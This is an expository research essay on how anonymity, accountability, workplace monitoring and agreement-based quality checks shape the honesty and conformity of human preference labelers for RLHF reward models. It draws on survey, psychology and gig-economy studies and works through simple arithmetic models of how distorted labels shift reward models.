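*Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes et al., 2012) describes three studies that compared college students who answered completely anonymously with students who did not. Anonymity sometimes increased reports of undesirable attributes, but it consistently made answers less accurate. Anonymous students were also more likely to "satisfice", which means settling for an acceptable answer without much thought. The researchers attribute these results to anonymity removing a reason to take care as well as a reason to lie.

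Other studies found that the survey methods that drew more admissions also drew more accurate answers. Gnambs and Kaspar describe one that compared students' reported grades with university records and found that students hid fewer bad grades in a web survey than on the telephone. Another checked reports of drug use against biological tests and found that answers given on a computer were more accurate than those given on paper. But these studies varied the medium people used to answer, while Lelkes and colleagues varied whether anybody could hold them to account. People may give their best answers when nobody is watching them but they still expect their work to count.

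Labelling platforms can replace a worker's name with a random code, which falls between full identification and the complete anonymity that Lelkes and colleagues studied. A worker with a code still has a record to protect, because her pay and access to projects can depend on her scores. The students in the experiment had no such record, so it is weak evidence against using codes, though better evidence against a system in which nobody can connect two labels from the same worker.

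Accountability works best when there is a fact to check. In *Over-Reporting of Voting*, Hanmer, Banks and White told some people that their answers would be checked against public records, and fewer of them falsely claimed to have voted. A labelling platform could similarly warn workers that it will check whether they noticed a wrong date or a broken formula. It has no such record for checking a worker's judgment of which of two condolence messages is kinder.

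### Who will read the answer?

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock review research on when expecting to have to justify a judgment improves it and when it makes it worse. Much depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. If they do, the easiest course is to move towards that view, but if they don't, they have to anticipate objections from several directions, which makes them think harder.

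Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the idea by asking 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants were promised confidentiality. The rest expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative, or did not describe. Half wrote down their thoughts before giving their views, and half afterwards.

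The researchers scored views from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal views. They also scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far a person recognised different sides of an issue and connected them.

| Expected audience | Views, thoughts written first | Views, thoughts written after | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
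| Nobody | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Somebody with unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a view, those who expected a liberal audience moved about 0.7 points in the liberal direction, and those who expected a conservative one moved about 0.4 points in the conservative direction. Those who knew nothing about their audience barely moved and wrote the most complex thoughts. When people had to state a view first, their views did not shift significantly towards the audience. Those who expected a conversation then wrote simpler thoughts, apparently to defend what they had already said.

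It is hard to tell how much of the shift was pretence. The shift shrank but did not disappear when Tetlock and colleagues took into account the thoughts that participants had listed. Some participants may have talked themselves into the audience's position. The National Academies, discussing professional analysts, also distinguish accountability that changes what people say they think from accountability that changes how they think. A worker who has come to agree with her reviewer gives an honest label, but the developer still loses the independent opinion it may have wanted.

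A preference worker can start in one of these situations and end up in the other. On her first day on a project with a code name and an unnamed client, she may not know what the reviewer prefers. If she expects to explain her choices, she has good reason to consider both answers carefully. She then starts to learn the reviewer's preferences from the instructions, quality scores and returned work. Once a reviewer has sent back her choice of a blunt answer about the restaurant, she knows the reviewer's view on bluntness. Most workers who get regular feedback on questions of taste are therefore in the situation that encourages conformity.

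Not all feedback has this effect. Project Marlin's freelancers did not know which models they were judging, so they could not favour the version they thought Anthropic wanted to win. A platform can also correct factual mistakes without revealing which style its reviewers like.

The order in which workers choose and explain may also matter. If a platform asks for the choice first, the explanation may mostly defend it. Asking for reasons first could improve the thinking of a worker who doesn't know the reviewer's taste, but it could also give a worker who does know it more time to adopt that taste. The participants in 1989 were discussing politics without pay, so a platform would have to test both orders on real preference tasks.

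In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should care more about how people reach a judgment than about which judgment they reach. A reviewer who asks whether the worker checked the restaurant's figures meets that condition better than one who asks why she didn't choose the same answer as everyone else.

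*Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with experienced staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information. The meeting resembles expert labelling more than a conversation between strangers about the death penalty does, because the participants were using their professional judgment.

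### How far do people go to please a researcher?

Experimenters have long worried about demand effects, in which participants guess what a study is meant to show and help to show it. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, created these effects on purpose to measure them. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money, taking risks and doing tedious work.

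Some participants read a weak hint that the researchers expected people with these instructions to do more, or less, than they normally would. Others read an open request to do more, or less, which began "You will do us a favor if you". The gap between people pushed upwards and people pushed downwards averaged 0.13 standard deviations for the hint and 0.6 for the request. It ranged from almost nothing for unpaid effort to 0.29 in a game about repaying trust for the hint, and from 0.23 to 1.06 for the request.

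Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and found less evidence that participants change their answers to suit researchers. In one experiment, participants chose between job candidates whose names suggested that they were black or white. The researchers told some participants which candidates they expected to do better, and why. Knowing what the researchers expected did not change the experimental results, and even paying participants to confirm it did not consistently change them.

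De Quidt and colleagues looked mainly at how much people did, such as how much money they gave away, while Mummolo and Peterson looked at the difference between two versions of an experiment. If a hint makes everybody slightly more generous in both versions, that difference stays the same. To change it on purpose, a participant would have to work out what people in the other version saw and how they would respond. A worker who wants to please her reviewer only has to click on the answer he would like. The share of workers who choose an answer is also a level, like the amount of money given away, so the study by de Quidt and colleagues is the better guide to preference labels.

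Inattention may also explain the small effects. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's suggestion that people in online surveys may not notice the researchers' hints. If he is right, the result is weak evidence about workers who read every comment from a reviewer because their next project depends on it.

We can roughly estimate what these numbers would mean for a reward model. Suppose that 60% of workers honestly prefer answer A, that the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve, and that pushing workers toward one answer has half the effect of the difference between pushing them toward A and pushing them toward B. A weak hint in favour of B would lower A's share from 60% to about 57%, the same as if one worker in 24 conformed. An open request for B would lower it to about 48%, so that B would win, the same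 as if one worker in five conformed.

The experiments involved games and simple work, so the shifts in real preference tasks could be larger or smaller. De Quidt and colleagues estimated that participants in the effort task valued pleasing the researcher as much as a 20% rise in the pay rate, even though they had no reason to expect further work from the researcher. This suggests that money would add to the effect for labelling workers, who may be trying to please the person who decides whether they get paid.

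*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Researchers can hide their hypothesis or show each person only one version of a task. Labelling platforms can do some of this, but guidelines that describe a good answer necessarily reveal part of what the developer wants.

### What workers worry about

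Workers can also protect themselves by giving less information. In *Privacy Violations in Crowd Work*, Xia, Wang and colleagues surveyed 435 people on MTurk in the summer of 2016 (194 in the United States, 181 in India and 60 elsewhere). They asked open questions and sorted the answers into types, so the figures count the people who raised a problem without being prompted.

| Problem | Worried about it | Had experienced it |
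|---|---|---|
| Tasks that asked for sensitive information | 21.6% | 25.5% |
| Use of data for a different purpose | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Being identified | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| Poor security | 12.2% | 2.1% |

More people worried about later misuse than had experienced it, perhaps because misuse is hard to discover. One woman sent a requester photographs of herself doing everyday things such as sweeping, and heard six months later that they were in an art exhibit. Another worker feared that many small disclosures would add up until "someone knows you better than your wife."

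About 40% of those surveyed expressed no privacy concerns. Some may have trusted Amazon, and others may not have known the risks. The survey also excluded anyone with an approval rate below 95%, so people who had lost work in disputes over their submissions were probably under-represented.

Some workers with concerns changed what they handed over. A man in Venezuela deleted most of his browsing history before he tried to upload it for a task. An American gave an app a disposable email address. Another American was reluctant but uploaded a picture of his health insurance card because the task paid $25. The survey shows that workers sometimes withhold or clean their data, but not how often.

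Sannon and Cosley (2019) studied these decisions more closely in *Privacy, Power, and Invisible Labor on Amazon Mechanical Turk* by interviewing 14 workers. The workers weighed the pay, the requester, the purpose of the task and how sensitive the question was. Some abandoned tasks that asked for too much, losing the time they had spent on them, and some gave false information, which risked rejection. The interviews show that workers do this and why, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens on MTurk, let alone on a platform where workers have already had to show their passports.

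### What false details do to the data

False personal details from labelers matter when a developer sorts labels by group, for example to learn whether women and men disagree about an answer, or to use jury learning, which gives each group a chosen weight. They don't harm a reward model trained without information about who gave each label.

Take two groups of equal size. In the first, 70% prefer answer A, and in the second, 40% do. If a share f of each group claims to belong to the other, the gap between them shrinks:

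observed gap = (1 − 2f) × true gap

If 10% of answers on each side are false, a true gap of 30 percentage points between groups shows up as 24, and if 20% are false, it shows up as 18. The developer would conclude that the groups agree more than they do, and buying more labels would not correct the mistake.

False claims of membership distort the results for small groups more than for large ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers belong to a religious minority, and 70% of them prefer answer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. If only 2% of the other 950 falsely claim to be members, perhaps because the project pays members more, the developer will count 69 members instead of 50. The group's apparent support for A will fall from 70% to about 62%.

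Real members may also hide their membership. If those with the most to fear choose "prefer not to say", the developer can see that information is missing. If they claim to belong to the majority instead, the data look complete, but only the members who felt safe enough to identify themselves are counted as members, and their opinions may differ from the opinions of those who hid.

An identity document can confirm a worker's age or nationality but not her politics or sexuality, and few workers would want a platform to check those. Developers therefore have to rely on workers to report such details truthfully. Workers have less reason to lie if they can decline to answer without losing work, and if developers collect the details only for projects that need them.

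### Which labels are sensitive?

Gnambs and Kaspar describe three things that make a question sensitive: it intrudes on a taboo subject, the answer could cause harm if others learned it, or the honest answer breaks a social norm. Some preference tasks have all three. A worker who compares two answers about abortion, blasphemy or gay marriage may reveal a view that could end a friendship or, in some countries, put her in danger. Ratings of sexual material can reveal her tastes. If she says a joke about immigrants is not offensive, a reviewer may think she is prejudiced.

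People can be reluctant to speak candidly about politics even when they face no punishment. Holbrook and Krosnick's *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports* found that fewer people in a telephone survey claimed to have voted when they could report it secretly than when an interviewer asked them directly. Labelling workers don't speak to an interviewer, but those who have to explain a political choice in writing know that a reviewer may read it.

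A single political label doesn't necessarily reveal a worker's views, because she may have picked the answer that was clearer or better sourced. That explanation becomes much less plausible when hundreds of her political labels are recorded under one worker ID.

Workers who conceal their preferences also tend to do so in the same direction. If 60% of workers prefer an answer that defends an unpopular view, but a quarter of them choose the alternative out of fear, the first answer's share falls to 45%. The reward model then learns that most people prefer the alternative. Methods such as randomised response, which adds random noise to individual answers, are meant to protect people while preserving the overall result.

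Arithmetic and most programming tasks have none of these features. A worker reveals little about herself by choosing the correct proof or the program that runs, and her errors reflect her skill more than her private life. For these tasks, a traceable worker ID probably reduces candour only slightly and may make workers more careful. Judging the restaurant answers falls in between. The worker has no secret to protect, but she may still choose the encouraging answer if she knows that her reviewer dislikes bluntness. Removing her name would do little to change that if the reviewer's verdict still determined her pay.

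## How do people behave when their work is monitored?

Software can record a worker's screen and typing whether or not it records her name. Employers usually justify such monitoring as a way to maintain performance. Psychologists have studied its effects since the 1980s, often in laboratories and call centres, and have found stronger evidence that it causes stress than that it improves work.

### Effort and stress

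Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, probably including many of the same studies. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome.

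| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | not measured | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen monitored person would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored person about 61% of the time. Neither figure for performance differs clearly from zero. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain (0.11) in the core tasks of a job, but Siegel and colleagues found no gain in the quantity or quality of work. The figures from Ravid and colleagues come from a 2020 draft, which they revised and published in 2023 as *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*.

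It is unclear whether the purpose of monitoring affects performance. In the 2020 draft, performance was better when employers monitored people to document their work or keep them safe (0.16), and slightly worse when employers gave no reason (−0.07). But the uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap, and Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes. Ravid and colleagues also found that people had more positive attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive, but that stress rose by about the same amount for every purpose they could examine. A platform that explains its screenshots may therefore reduce workers' resentment but not their stress.

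Feedback seems to add to the stress of being monitored. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.27 when the system gave people feedback, and −0.02 when it did not. Labelling workers whose platforms score their answers are monitored with feedback.

Most of these studies measured performance by speed, correct entries or ratings of call-centre staff. In one, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. The results are good evidence that monitoring does not automatically make people more careful, but they provide little evidence about tasks where careful people disagree.

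Monitoring by people may work better than monitoring by software alone. In VoxChina's *Money or Monitoring*, employees in China who received extra monitoring got higher scores from their managers, probably because the monitors offered specific guidance, but they were also more likely to quit. A higher score would be harder to interpret in preference labelling, because a worker can earn it by reading more carefully or by choosing what her reviewer likes.

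### Why monitored people may break more rules

People follow rules partly because they fear punishment and partly because they have standards of their own. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) argues that monitoring can weaken the influence of those standards. The article summarises two studies that the same researchers published in full as *Stripped of Agency*.

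An initial survey covered more than 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were more likely than the others to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This does not establish that monitoring caused the behavior, because a company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

In the second study, an experiment, Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a series of tasks, told half of them they would be under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone an opportunity to cheat. Those told about the surveillance were more likely to cheat, but the article does not report how much more likely. Siegel and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 suggests that the effect is usually small, though their data include work by Thiel's team and come almost entirely from existing workplaces.

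Thiel and colleagues attribute the cheating to a weaker sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. The researchers also varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether they received the promised cash. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat.

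A labelling worker could similarly reason that if the platform records everything, catching careless work is the platform's job. Unpaid waiting time or an unexplained suspension might make that attitude more common. But Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter acts that an employer can detect and punish, such as theft by restaurant staff. Pasting in a chatbot's explanation is one such act. Choosing the answer on the left without reading either answer is much harder to detect, because a worker who waits a few minutes before clicking looks the same on a screen recording as one who has read both.

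### How people evade monitoring

Some people satisfy the monitoring system instead of doing the work it is supposed to measure. For *It's Always a Losing Game*, Sum, Shi and Fox (2024) interviewed ten employees and managers and analysed 200 Reddit posts about surveillance at work. They found people hiding what they did, using technical tricks, deliberately slowing down and quitting. They also cite earlier research in which call-centre staff left lines open after a customer hung up, or pretended to be on the phone.

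A remote employee can do something similar with a mouse jiggler, a cheap device that keeps the cursor moving so the computer appears to be in use. On a labelling platform, a jiggler could make a worker who had left her desk look like one thinking hard about a difficult pair of answers. If the platform used activity records to find careful workers, it would then give her more work.

Workers can evade monitoring without deceiving anyone. Sum and colleagues describe a study of London bus drivers who changed how they drove so that the monitoring system would not flag them. A labelling worker might similarly stop looking up unfamiliar facts in another browser tab, because frequent tab switching can make her look like a chatbot user. Her labels could be worse as a result, even though her record would look cleaner.

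The posts and interviews show that people use these tactics, but not how often. Seventy of the 200 posts came from the forum r/antiwork, whose members are presumably more hostile to employers than most people. The sample also excluded forums for particular companies and industries, including the main one for MTurk, so it provides little evidence about online piecework.

### Who accepts a monitored job?

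Workers who dislike monitoring can also refuse monitored jobs, if they can afford to. In *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2023) ran experiments on MTurk and Prolific to measure how much extra pay workers wanted to accept a monitored job. The average was $1.80 an hour on MTurk (about 37.5% of their usual hourly earnings) and $1.60 on Prolific (about 28.6%).

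It is unclear how these figures apply to better-paid labelling. A doctor earning $100 an hour might want the same $1.60, which would barely affect a developer's costs, or the same 28.6%, which would add almost $29 an hour. Her screen might also show more that she needs to keep private, such as messages about patients.

Liang and colleagues varied three features of the monitoring: how much information the employer collected, whether it disclosed its policy, and whether people could remove sensitive information. People became less willing to accept a job as the employer collected more. Disclosure made them more willing only when the employer collected little. Letting people remove sensitive information did not significantly reduce their concerns about intensive monitoring. If this holds for labelling, a platform that takes a screenshot every minute would have to collect less or pay more to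 win over reluctant workers, because explaining the policy or letting them delete images would not be enough.

Monitoring can attract workers as well as deter them. The dissertation *IT-enabled Monitoring in the Gig Economy* (Liang, 2019) examines what happened when the job site Freelancer introduced monitoring for hourly projects in February 2014, using fixed-price projects, which were not monitored, as a comparison. Monitoring raised the number of bids on hourly projects by 24.7%, mainly because people with no previous experience on the site began to bid.

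Employers also relied less on bidders' reputation for effort, because they could now see whether somebody was working, though a reputation for ability mattered as much as before. Screen monitoring might likewise help the operators of a labelling platform trust newcomers. However, the 24.7% figure is for bids, and more applicants do not necessarily produce better labels.

The evidence on gender is contradictory. In the 2023 experiments, women were more willing than men to accept monitored jobs, because they had fewer privacy concerns and saw monitoring as better protection against not being paid. In the dissertation, Liang found that monitoring widened the gap between men's and women's pay because they avoided it to different degrees, which implies that women avoided it more. A developer therefore cannot predict from this research whether monitoring would leave it with more or fewer women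 workers.

Monitoring can alter a reward model by changing who does the work, even if every label is honest. Suppose workers compare two answers to a parent who wants to track a teenager's phone. Half of the workers strongly dislike being monitored, and 70% of them prefer the answer that advises against tracking. Among the other half, 50% prefer it, so 60% of all the workers do. That share falls to about 57% if monitoring drives away half of those who dislike it, and to 50% if it drives away all of them. The effect would be greatest for tasks about privacy, such as those in PrivacyAlign, where workers judged whether an AI assistant had revealed too much.

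### Withholding knowledge from an AI system

Workers who accept monitoring may still hold back some of what they know. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether workers hold back when they learn that records of their work can train AI. They recruited 1,039 full-time employees in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to watch one of two videos, both about two minutes long. Both videos described AI systems that handle customer calls, file expense reports and make slides. Only one explained that such systems can learn from the call recordings, mouse clicks and keystrokes that employers collect.

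The participants then said what they would be willing to share with their main employer and how they would behave if it monitored them.

| Response | Saw the video that did not mention worker data | Saw the video about worker data |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% |
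| Would make less use of monitored systems | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Would work more slowly | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Would do lower-quality work | 7.5% | 7.7% |

Cullen and colleagues combined five measures of unwillingness, including the first three in the table, into an index of withholding, which was about 35% higher among people who had learned how their data could be used. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but of the individual differences in the table, only the one for documentation is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence for evasion is weaker. More people said they would avoid monitored systems, such as official chat platforms and shared folders, but the combined measure of slower, worse and more secretive work did not rise significantly. Almost nobody responded to the video by planning to do worse work.

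These answers are hypothetical, and a person who tells a researcher that she would refuse her employer may not refuse when her employer asks. Cullen and colleagues therefore also asked about the participants' second source of income, answering surveys on Prolific. They described a project to build an AI system that answers surveys as people would, and asked each participant for permission to use their responses to develop it. The share who gave permission fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 92.0%.

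The researchers then asked how much participants would want for a 100-minute survey to train such a system. People who had seen the video about worker data asked for an average of $63, and the others asked for $49. Among participants who also read a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high, the averages were $42 for those who had seen the worker data video and $37 for the others. Neither difference between the video groups is statistically significant. The lower prices after the reminder suggest that people who know what their data are worth to a developer may still not feel able to charge for them.

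The draft, dated September 2025, is marked preliminary and incomplete. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a newer version from March 2026 with stronger evidence. Cullen and colleagues offered 971 people on Prolific a $10 bonus in exchange for their past survey data. Among those who had learned that such data can train AI, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Refusing meant giving up the $10, so this result is much more convincing than a stated intention. Even people who had not seen the explanation refused far more often than participants in the earlier experiment, so the two requests must have differed in more than the payment, and neither experiment's refusal rate is a reliable guide to what people would do on a labelling platform.

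Labelling workers already know that AI companies will train models on their labels, so a video explaining this would tell them nothing new. They might react more strongly to learning that a platform could also train models on their screen recordings. Workers would probably also withhold more in some kinds of work than in others. A lawyer who chooses the better of two contracts reveals little about how she decided. If she also has to write a rubric, she must spell out the warning signs that clients pay her to notice. She could choose the better contract honestly and still leave the most valuable signs out of the rubric, without writing anything false.

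A registered trial called *The Price of Obsolescence* is due to study a similar decision among factory workers in and around Delhi, who would record their actions to train machines. The registry lists it as in development, with a planned start in September 2026.

### Who should own records of work?

Cullen and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why employees might withhold knowledge and what could persuade them to share it. The model has one firm, several employees and two periods. In the first period, each employee decides how much of her knowledge to reveal, and the firm trains an AI system on what the employees reveal. In the second, the firm and each employee bargain over her pay, and the firm can use the AI system in her place if they don't agree.

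Let θ be the value she can produce, α the value the AI system can produce without her, and γ the share she gets of whatever the firm would lose if she left. If the firm owns the data, her pay in the second period is

pay = γ × max(θ − α, 0)

Suppose she can produce 100 and γ is one half. Without AI, the firm would lose all 100 if she left, so she earns 50. If the AI system can produce 60, the firm would lose only 40, so she earns 20. If she withheld enough knowledge to limit the system to 20, she would earn 40. She has to weigh the extra 20 against the effort of hiding what she knows. The gain shrinks once her colleagues have taught the system most of what it needs, because withholding her own knowledge then does little to protect her pay.

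The table applies the model to different kinds of ownership, assuming that everybody shares all their knowledge and that all employees know the same things.

| Arrangement | Pay if the AI system can produce 60 | Pay if it can produce 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 50 |
| The firm owns the data | 20 | 0 |
| Each employee owns her own data | 20 | 0 |
| Employees own the data collectively | 50 | 60 |

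If each employee owns her data, she no longer has a reason to withhold what she knows, because revealing more gives her more to sell. But when all the employees know the same things, owning her data doesn't raise her pay. If she refuses to sell, the firm can train the same system on her colleagues' data and lose nothing. When the employees own the data collectively, the firm would have no data and no staff if the two sides failed to agree. The employees can therefore bargain over everything the firm produces, including what the AI system adds.

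Among participants who had seen the video about worker data, the only ones Cullen and colleagues asked, most nevertheless liked the idea of owning and selling their own data (64% in a chart in the draft, about 70% in the text). Collective ownership appealed to 46%, as did a ban on using work data to develop AI.

Individual ownership of ordinary preference labels would do workers little good. In a dataset as large as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, one worker's labels barely affect the reward model, so she could not demand much for them or gain much by withholding her honest opinion. A specialist in a rare disease could demand more for her labels and would gain more by withholding her opinion.

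Collective ownership would also be harder to arrange on a labelling platform than in the model. The researchers acknowledge that highly skilled and less skilled employees might disagree over how to divide the money. In the model, the firm cannot hire anybody outside the group, but a platform whose workers in one country demanded more could recruit in another.

### From monitored work to preference labels

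None of these studies randomly assigned monitoring to workers and then compared their preference labels. The studies in the two meta-analyses mostly measured speed, accuracy and ratings, Thiel and colleagues measured cheating, and Cullen and colleagues measured willingness to share knowledge. The experiments on accountability measured opinions, but their participants expected to defend those opinions to another person, not to have software record their screens. It is therefore unknown whether recording alone makes workers conform, or whether a reviewer must also judge their choices.

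A change in the labels would not show whether monitoring had made workers more careful or more conformist, because both can have the same effect. For example, on the pair of answers where 60% of workers honestly prefer A, A's observed share is 58% if one worker in five is careless and chooses at random. If monitoring made everybody pay attention, the share would rise to 60%. It would also rise to 60% if the careless workers stayed careless and about one worker in 21 began choosing A to please a reviewer. In both cases the developer would see slightly more agreement and could easily conclude that monitoring had improved the labels.

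## Do quality checks push workers towards the expected answer?

When a reviewer marks a worker's choice as wrong, she learns a good deal about the reviewer's taste, which she can't learn from having her screen recorded. If she also loses money or access to projects, she has a reason to choose differently next time. Scoring is therefore more likely than monitoring to make workers' labels conform. The riskiest kind of scoring is an agreement filter, which keeps or pays workers according to how often they match other workers, reviewers or researchers.

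Agreement filters flag careless workers, but they also flag careful workers whose judgments differ, and a platform can't tell the two apart from their agreement scores alone.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose workers in 2022

OpenAI recruited labelers for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the entrance test. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt and flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political text. The researchers did the same tasks and looked for at least 75% agreement with their own labels, but they treated this as a soft cutoff and made the final choice by judgment.

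In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic assessed workers by their writing rather than filtering them by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with a model would also judge its answers well. They checked the writing of about 20 workers who had supplied roughly 80% of the early data, and banned a few people for very poor work. When they later compared workers' choices with their own, the two agreed only about 63% of the time.

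Anthropic's method gave workers more room to disagree, but also to make mistakes. For example, they often preferred answers containing broken web links, a mistake that a stricter check might have caught. All 19 OpenAI workers who answered an anonymous survey agreed that their instructions were clear, but the survey went only to people who had passed the test. Neither team measured whether its method made labels more or less honest.

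### What developers have reported since

Developers have published little about this in recent years. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of their disclosures, reports that Meta tested candidates for its Llama 2 project partly on their "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines". The survey could not establish whether the test applied to the people who compared answers, and found nothing further on the subject in Meta's later reports. Liu and colleagues say the industry now relies heavily on checking by experts, which suggests that agreement still counts for a lot.

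For its 2025 dataset HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed most for each pair of answers. This rule filters labels instead of workers. If five people split three to two on a simple choice between two answers, such a rule drops the two dissenting labels and leaves three identical ones. But a worker has no reason to change her label if she loses no pay when a developer drops it.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), a research project on training models to be both helpful and harmless, used a stricter rule. The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of what they checked. The researchers said they did not require 100% agreement partly because of the cost and partly because it risked adding their own biases.

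Even 90% is high agreement for matters of taste. Two people who judge a pair honestly and independently agree 90% of the time only when opinion splits about 95/5, and real preferences are often much more divided. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and found real disagreement about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs. A project can reach 90% if its pairs are easy, if its guidelines settle most cases, or if workers have learned to predict the researchers' answers.

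### When does honesty pay?

Return to the worker who prefers the blunt answer about the restaurant. A reviewer will check her choice, and three quantities affect what she does:

- q is the probability, as she sees it, that the reviewer shares her view.
- L is what a mismatch costs her, in lost pay or future work.
- c is her discomfort at reporting something she doesn't believe, expressed in money.

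If she answers honestly, she expects to lose (1 − q)L. If she chooses the other answer, she expects to lose qL and also bears the discomfort c. Honesty costs her no more than misreporting when

(1 − q)L ≤ qL + c

which rearranges to

q ≥ 1/2 − c/(2L)

Suppose her discomfort is worth $2. The table shows how sure she must be of the reviewer's agreement before honesty pays.

| Cost of a mismatch (L) | Honesty pays if q is at least |
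|---|---|
| $2 | 0% |
| $4 | 25% |
| $10 | 40% |
| $50 | 48% |

With no penalty, she is honest as long as she minds misreporting even slightly, so recording her screen need not affect her choice if nobody scores the recording. The threshold also never rises above one half. A worker who thinks the reviewer probably agrees with her has no reason to misreport, however harsh the penalty, so only workers who expect to be in the minority are under pressure to do so.

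The discomfort c varies with the task. A doctor would probably find it hard to endorse a dangerous dose, but might not mind calling a slightly stiff reply the friendlier one. Some workers may have no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available, especially on questions of value. For such a worker, c is close to zero, and a small hint about the reviewer's taste could decide the label.

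A platform can't solve the problem just by lowering L, because the penalty is also what makes careful reading worthwhile. Let e be the effort of reading both answers properly, and m the share of her honest labels that match the reviewer's. A careful worker expects to pay (1 − m)L + e, and one who flips a coin expects to pay L/2. Careful work is the better choice only if

L ≥ e/(m − 1/2)

If the effort of reading the answers is worth $1 to her and her honest labels match 70% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $5 to make her read them. But if her discomfort at misreporting is also worth $1, a $5 penalty makes her give the expected answer whenever she thinks her honest label has less than a 40% chance of matching. So the smallest penalty that makes her read the answers also makes her hide some of her opinions.

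### What the reward model learns

Suppose 60% of workers prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reviewers favour A, and half of the workers who prefer B report A instead. The labels then split 80/20 rather than 60/40. Only one label in five is false, but by the Bradley–Terry formula, the implied reward gap between A and B more than triples, from 0.41 to 1.39.

A gap of the wrong size can do harm even when its sign is right. Suppose workers like A for its warmth, and the reward model has separately learned to score accurate answers 0.8 higher than inaccurate ones. An accurate but cool answer beats a warm but inaccurate one if the gap for warmth is the honest 0.41, but loses if the gap is 1.39. Training then pushes the language model towards the warm, inaccurate answer.

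Agreement between two randomly chosen workers would also rise, from 52% to 68%, so a team that measures quality by agreement would see the change as an improvement.

### How often does a careful dissenter fail?

Gold questions can have the same effect as a reviewer if the answer key reflects the platform's own taste. On the ten-question test described earlier, which has a pass mark of 80%, a careful worker whose honest answers match the key 70% of the time has a 62% chance of failing.

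She would fail more often on a longer test. With 20 questions and the same pass mark, she would fail 76% of the time, because the extra questions measure more precisely how often she disagrees with the key. A worker who matched the key 63% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers, would fail the ten-question test 78% of the time.

The 70% figure is plausible. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), highly educated, specially trained staff and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and gave the same verdict on 70%. They gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, and in the rest one group saw a tie and the other did not. A test that counted a tie as a mismatch would fail many workers who never contradicted the answer key. Agreement should be higher than 70% on gold questions about plain facts, so these failure rates apply mainly to tests of taste.

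If the dissenting worker guesses the expected answer on half of the questions where she disagrees with the key, she matches it 85% of the time, and her chance of passing rises to 82%, from 38% when she answers honestly. But gold questions look like ordinary tasks, so she has to guess throughout her work, and about 15% of all her labels become false.

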